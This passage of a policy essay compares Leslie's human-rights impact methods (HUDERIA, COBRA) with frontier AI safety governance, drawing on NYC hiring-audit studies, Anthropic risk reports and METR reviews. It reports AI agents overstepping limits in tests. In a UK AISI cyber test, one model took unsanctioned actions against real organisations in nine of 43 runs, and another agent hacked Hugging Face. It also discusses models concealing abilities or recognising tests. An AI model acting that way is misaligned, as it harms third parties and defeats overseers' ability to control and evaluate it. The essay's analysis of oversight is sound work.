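| Allow no exemption for national security | Not met in the treaty, which lets states exempt it |

Most of the answers follow from the method's legal status, which means that even its best advice on outside review or publication cannot bind a reluctant department. The ministers' support for the practical tools was also mild. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), their deputies "took note" of the COBRA resources in February 2026. The remedies that fared best require the least from governments, such as regular review, in which the department would check its own work.

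The Council of Europe can fairly answer that national legislatures are better placed to create regulators and appeal routes. A government is free to meet the treaty's duty to manage AI risks by making HUDERIA compulsory and creating a regulator, but nothing in HUDERIA encourages reluctant governments to do so.

The two organisations also raised a problem that they did not solve. There are too many AI systems to assess them all fully, so someone has to pick out the risky ones first, but it is unclear how anyone can know a system's risks before assessing it. The Council of Europe's answer is COBRA, but if the project team runs it, the team's own assessment determines whether the more demanding stages happen.

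### Evidence from UK government

Neither the workbook pilots nor the Ukrainian trial shows that Leslie's frameworks changed a system. But UK auditors have examined the government's wider arrangements for AI, which affect how seriously departments have to take any guide.

The 2021 National AI Strategy, which called for an update to Leslie's guidance, also aimed to make the public sector an exemplar of safe and ethical AI. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) found that this work was spread across many bodies without supporting governance arrangements, clear accountabilities, an implementation plan or performance metrics. It would be unfair to blame the guide for how the government managed its strategy. But the finding is relevant to the charge of box-ticking, because without metrics the government could not tell whether its ethical commitments were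 having any effect. It could count publications, but by that measure the eight workbooks would have been a success whether or not anyone used them.

The government discloses its use of algorithms mainly through the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for public bodies to describe their algorithmic tools. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, so the benefits model would need a record. In February 2026 the responsible minister said the standard was in a "phased mandatory rollout" and that departments were regularly adding records to a central repository, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

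The number of records is a poor measure of compliance unless we also know how many tools should have one. Later that month the same minister told parliament that departments were deploying a growing number of AI tools, according to Parallel Parliament. If departments deploy tools faster than they describe them, the repository can grow every month while covering a shrinking share of the tools in use. Even from a complete repository, claimants would learn only that the benefits model exists and how it works, not whether the department had treated them fairly.

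The National Audit Office has since turned to the people who supervise project teams. Its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) is for the audit and risk assurance committees that oversee AI in public bodies. Addressing these committees is sensible because they did not design the model and can ask why a promised review never took place. But they belong to the same organisations as the teams, and the guide is again only advisory.

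### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is much closer to what the critics wanted. In force since July 2023, it requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day. The law has nothing to do with Leslie, and its audits are much narrower than his assessments, but it shows what happens when a scheme has independent assessors and legal force.

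For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and contacted the employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

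The researchers explain why nobody can conclude that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. In practice, each employer decides whether its tool meets this test. Two companies could use identical software and have different duties because they describe their hiring process differently. A missing audit may mean that an employer uses no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, is still looking for an auditor or has hidden a bad result. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

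The published results also look suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail this test. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

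Selective publication is a plausible explanation, because publishing a ratio of 0.7 could invite a discrimination lawsuit that costs an employer far more than the city's fine, but the researchers could not prove it. Their findings are also limited because the sample favoured employers that hire Cornell graduates, the law was only a few months old, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

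A later audit found problems that the law's newness does not explain. The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also phoned the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Because the department relied on complaints to find violations, an employer that published nothing faced little risk of enforcement. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better complaint handling and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

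The city's oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness. State auditors found in 2026 that the city relied on agencies to report which tools they used (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). A city spokesperson replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. This may be real progress, but it doesn't show whether the documentation is complete, which was the criticism.

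New York's experience strengthens the case against voluntary methods, but it also shows that a legal requirement can be too weak. Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law were right to ask for a statutory footing, since guidance alone can't oblige an unwilling organisation to do anything. New York's law provided for fines and independent auditors, yet an employer could still decide that the law did not cover its tool, or publish a bad ratio without having to improve it. A compulsory HUDERIA could fail in the same way if departments ran COBRA themselves and nobody checked the low ratings. To avoid this, a government would need to let a regulator decide which systems are covered, give it the staff to look for violations without waiting for complaints, and prohibit systems from producing certain results.

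### Leslie's own account of failed governance

Leslie agrees with much of this diagnosis. In *Future Shock*, Leslie and Perini (2024) ask why the spread of generative AI led to an international crisis of policy and governance after years of work on standards, policies and ethical frameworks. They describe growing public concern about the hazards of rapid commercialisation and a lack of regulatory mechanisms that could deal with them.

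They attribute the crisis partly to missing capacity. Governments were not properly enforcing existing laws, including those on data protection and intellectual property, and regulators lacked expertise in AI. The bodies that write standards for trustworthy AI were not democratic enough. Companies used ethical language to avoid real constraints, a practice known as ethics washing, and some states helped them by deregulating.

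The other part of their explanation is scale. As developers trained larger models on more data, the models became harder to understand and their training data harder to examine. Companies then released them so widely and quickly that a model's flaws could affect whole societies. A few corporations controlled most of the data, computing power and skills, so their commercial priorities largely determined how fast this happened. The benefits department could document its own choices perfectly and still know very little about a model it rented from one of these companies.

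*Future Shock* answers the accusation that Leslie mistakes good documents for good governance. In it, he and Perini blame weak enforcement and ethics washing as directly as his critics do. He can also point out that his team designed the 2021 proposal to help organisations comply with a binding framework, and that the Council of Europe's member governments, not he, decided HUDERIA would have no legal effect.

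The essay is less successful as a defence of voluntary methods. If years of frameworks and standards, including Leslie's own, did not prevent the crisis, this suggests that such work achieves little without enforcement. Even if the frameworks were sound and governments failed to back them, as a defender could argue, a method for organisations that face no penalty has to work without that backing. Leslie chose to let project teams judge themselves in the 2019 guide, without pressure from diplomats. His methods can still help a team that wants to find its own mistakes, and the resulting records would be valuable to a regulator, but the methods offer much less protection against a team that has already decided what to do.

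## How Leslie's approach compares with frontier AI safety governance

Frontier AI governance focuses on severe dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, such as help in making weapons, large-scale hacking and systems that escape human control. Leslie's main objection is that it neglects who decides what to build. He and 16 co-authors argued this in *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest* (2024), a response to the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima Process in autumn 2023. They say officials announced a turning point in human history and then produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch safety institutes.

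Leslie and his co-authors argue that the summit gave too much attention to unforeseen capabilities and pre-release tests. They care more about who sets the agenda for frontier AI, who controls the means of producing it, and who gains or suffers as a result. The Alan Turing Institute's introductory workbook defines agenda-setting power as the power to set an agenda that another actor must follow, which narrows that actor's options. A minister who asks a benefits department for a fraud model instead of more caseworkers has used this power before the project team starts an impact assessment. A laboratory uses it when it decides to train a model that can do AI research. Outside testers may later find that model dangerous, but they were not asked whether the laboratory should build something else.

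Leslie and his co-authors want societies to treat AI as a global public utility under democratic control, with communities helping to set its direction. This goes much further than the 2019 guide or HUDERIA, which leave most decisions to project teams and national authorities. Safety researchers would still face a problem, because a publicly controlled laboratory could train a model that hides its abilities during tests. Such a model would still need testing, although democratic control would change who is accountable for it and perhaps how quickly it was built.

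Leslie also takes risks from the models themselves seriously. Besides opacity and hasty release, he and Perini warn in *Future Shock* of misuse, capabilities that emerge as models grow, and failures that cascade through other systems. Safety researchers also test for emergent capabilities, so the two sides disagree mostly about priorities and remedies.

His public remarks fit this reading. In November 2023 he led an event on data justice and children's rights alongside the AI Safety Summit, and likened the neglect of AI's effects on children to "a ticking timebomb", according to Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie Leads AI Fringe Event putting Children's rights and inequality* (2023). In June 2024 he told another audience that the potential weaponisation of generative AI needed immediate attention, the university reported.

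Leslie's clearest remarks on severe risks date from 2023 and 2024, so it is unclear what he thinks about the risk of human extinction, or whether the incidents of 2026 have changed his mind. In a much blunter comment for the Science Media Centre, Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Turing, called the idea that AI could threaten humanity's future unrealistic and suspected big technology companies of using it as a distraction. Leslie's published arguments don't commit him to that view, since he can believe that the summit spent too long on model tests and still want somebody to run them.

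### The two methods side by side

The table sets Leslie's 2019 guide and his team's 2021 proposal against frontier practice in late 2026.

| | Leslie's methods | Frontier governance |
|---|---|---|
| Object of assessment | A system in a particular setting | A model's capabilities and conduct, and the safeguards around it |
| Assessor | The project team, with affected people | The developer, with government testers and outside evaluators |
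| Evidence | Records, checks for bias, consultation | Capability tests, staged temptations to misbehave, monitoring, incidents |
| Trigger for action | A project stage or a risk rating | A capability threshold or an incident |
| Power to stop a release | The team or its department | The developer and, in the EU, the European Commission |

Frontier developers have sometimes paused or slowed work because of safety findings. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed that it had passed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Eleven days later, X-Risk Daily reported, the company said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, because an agent under test had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Neither the UK workbook pilots nor the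 Ukrainian trial of HUDERIA has produced a comparable record of anyone stopping work.

OpenAI nonetheless ran the tests and chose the response itself, and a company can also rewrite its own rules. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the third version of its safety policy dropped a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. He added that its separate compliance framework sets no binding rules for the models it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Council of Europe gave a similar reason for letting governments adapt HUDERIA. The reason is respectable in both cases, since a rule written for last year's models may suit this year's badly, but flexibility leaves outsiders with little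 to enforce.

The EU has gone further than either. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Leslie's methods have never had this kind of legal power behind them. But the scope of the Commission's power is uncertain. Several of the year's worst incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests inside a laboratory, The Next Web reported in October.

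### What each method misses

Leslie's methods start from a known use. For example, a team can list the people a benefits model affects because it knows which claims the model will rank. A general-purpose agent has no fixed use. The research institute Data & Society, which warned about HUDERIA in 2021, describes agents in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) as systems that turn a simple goal into a plan of many steps and can carry it out through connected software.

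In a test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was then usual in the institute's cyber tests, and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. In nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An assessor working from the description of the exercise could reasonably have concluded that it affected nobody outside the institute, but who was at risk depended on what the model did once it was running.

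Examining the agent's setting would still have helped. An assessor who asked what else the agent could reach would have found the open internet connection, which the institute no longer enables by default. The incident exposed a fault in the model's conduct, but one of the first remedies was to change the model's surroundings, which Leslie tells teams to examine.

Data & Society recommends that oversight follow an agent's work as it moves from individual use into an institution's infrastructure, and that the people overseeing it have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Suppose a caseworker in the benefits department starts using an agent to summarise letters, and a colleague later connects it to the payment system. An assessment of the summaries would not show how the agent can now affect claimants. Leslie's reviews happen at stages of a project, and a department could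 adapt them by requiring a new review whenever an agent gets new permissions.

Frontier tests have the opposite gap. If the department replaced its fraud model with a frontier agent, it might have strong evidence that the agent refuses to help make weapons and rarely deceives its users. This evidence wouldn't show whether the agent flags more correct claims from one group than from another, which depends on local claims, how often each group makes mistakes and what caseworkers do with the flags. Nor would it show ministers whether the state should depend on a handful of companies for such a tool. Anthropic's risk reports cover catastrophic harm and aren't presented as answering these questions, so an official who took a low risk rating as general clearance would be misusing them.

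### Safety cases and assurance cases

Anthropic's argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, has much the same form as the assurance case in the 2021 proposal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument into eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can conceal, and that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports the latter claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments on deliberately adversarial training, an examination of the training it actually used, and tests of the finished models. It then lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

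There is no evidence that Leslie's team influenced this format. Leslie's team and Anthropic could both have drawn on older practice in safety engineering. Leslie and his colleagues wanted such arguments for fairness, accountability and explainability, and they wanted affected people to take part in the underlying assessment. Anthropic instead argues about the probability of catastrophe, mostly from technical evidence that outsiders can't obtain. It also had Claude review the assessment, but this was hardly an independent review because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

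Still, Anthropic, a frontier AI company, now publishes the kind of argument that the Council of Europe left out of HUDERIA. Its critics can identify the claim they doubt and say what evidence would support it, while a claimants' organisation reading a HUDERIA mitigation plan has no equivalent argument to examine.

### Doubts about frontier self-assessment

A detailed argument can still rest on weak evidence. The August report runs to 186 pages and raised Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of it for security specialists. Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous use. Its best task-based tests of whether AI could automate AI research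 had saturated, meaning that models scored too highly for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic had these problems despite its funding and specialist staff, so a benefits department could also miss problems even if it filled in COBRA carefully.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates dangerous capabilities in AI, raised a more serious doubt in its October 2026 review of the misalignment argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Reassurance based on limited capabilities weakens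 as models improve. The benefits department would be in a similar position if its model had harmed few people only because caseworkers rarely used it.

The review's terms were also weak. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR's conclusions didn't change during the company's check. But under such terms, the public can learn about a review only if the company allows it, much as New York job seekers saw only the bias audits that employers chose to publish.

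Anthropic has since loosened its control. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, and no longer had a veto over what they published. The difference showed in November, when METR's evaluators published their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

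Readers can't fully check that judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. That is fair, and Leslie's 2019 guide has a similar exception for details that would help people game a system. METR was free to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, the evaluators have learned far more from the new access than the public has.

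In September 2026, before the new terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and employs people who are too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The loss of the veto answers part of this criticism, but the 2021 critics of HUDERIA wanted a forum that could impose consequences, and METR can only ask questions and pass judgement.

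*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a problem that greater independence wouldn't solve. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. They do report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on those benchmarks. New York's auditors at least had an agreed formula for comparing selection rates, so on this point frontier assurance is less mature than the narrow bias audits that critics of responsible AI governance already considered inadequate.

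### Threat and priorities in UK policy

Research on British policy gives some support to Leslie's concern about who sets the agenda. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) found that after the release of popular generative models in late 2022 and early 2023, the UK shifted its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and to language that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Cheung treats the ability to set the digital policy agenda as a distinct source of power, which could reduce the harms of digital technology or make them worse.

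This finding doesn't show whether the warnings were true, because governments also change course in response to accurate ones. A company that warns its product could endanger humanity also weakens its own case against regulation. Mittelstadt, whose comparison with medicine appeared in the previous section, has since drawn on such warnings. In October 2026, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued in *Expert Comment* that people should not settle for the prospect of a richer economy while AI companies, which depend on the public's money and support, warn that their products could be an existential danger.

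Safety researchers reply that severe risks need specialised attention before it is certain they will occur. In July 2023 a coalition from universities, think tanks and industry introduced the term "frontier" AI for models whose abilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as by significantly helping someone acquire weapons of mass destruction. Writing in Lawfare, members of the coalition urged governments to prepare before the next generation of models arrived. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concedes that nobody is sure how to measure these risks or when they will appear, but argues that this uncertainty is the reason to regulate. It says regulation should, for now, mainly help policymakers and the public understand the risks.

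They also start at the frontier because a small regulator could follow every firm there. Only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The same regulator could not supervise every public office that uses AI to rank benefit claims. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that society is most likely to be caught unprepared by capabilities that have only just appeared.

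Events in 2026 have strengthened this reply. Agents under test attacked real organisations, so early work on containing them looks prudent, and it is harder to call the whole subject a distraction. But hacking a company is far less serious than causing human extinction, and the incidents don't settle how likely extinction is. They also don't answer the objection from Leslie and his co-authors, because even if a regulator learns exactly what a few firms' models can do, those firms can still decide what to build next.

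### Combining the two

Some researchers want to combine the technical and social sides of the problem. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), from a laboratory at Delft University of Technology, criticises the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by experts from many countries, and proposes an approach from system safety. Engineers in that field look for the causes of accidents in how equipment, people and organisations interact. This approach suits the UK test well because the harm resulted from a combination of the model's conduct, the open connection and the missing safeguards.

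Frontier evaluators are moving towards Leslie's idea of examining a system where people use it, though for their own reasons. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot from those months, which studied agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and assessed the risk that they could operate without their developers' control. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR judged periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than an assessment of one model at its release. However, these evaluators study use inside the laboratory, so they learn about its staff and security but nothing about benefit claimants.

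On the human rights side, the UN Human Rights Council adopted its first detailed resolution devoted to AI on 6 October 2026. It calls for impact assessments to help states and businesses deal with harm to human rights, though Yuval Shany finds that it falls short in several ways in *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, written for the Institute for Ethics in AI. The two communities also consult each other, though these contacts don't amount to a shared method. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has taken evidence from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and the Turing Institute was among the reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

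An assurance case could supply one. If the benefits department wanted to use a frontier agent, the goal of the case might be to show that the agent is safe and fair for deciding which benefit claims to check. The developer would have to provide evidence that the agent stays within its permissions, and evaluators with inside access would test that evidence. The department would support the claims about error rates, delays and appeals, and claimants' organisations would challenge them. Either the developer or the department would have to reopen the argument when the model was changed or connected to something new. The approach is weakest where evidence is redacted, because officials can't judge a developer's claim without seeing the evidence for it. They would have to rely on an evaluator or regulator who had seen it, and that body would need the power to keep the agent out of use.

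This arrangement would govern what a department buys, but Leslie and his co-authors also ask who decides what companies build. Others concerned with AI safety have begun to ask this too. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that the people building the most powerful systems have publicly called the pace too fast and said that none of them can slow down alone. It demands a public answer about who controls the speed of development. If those builders are right, a single company's power to halt a release is weaker in practice than on paper, and slowing down would require an agreement among developers or a government able to impose one.
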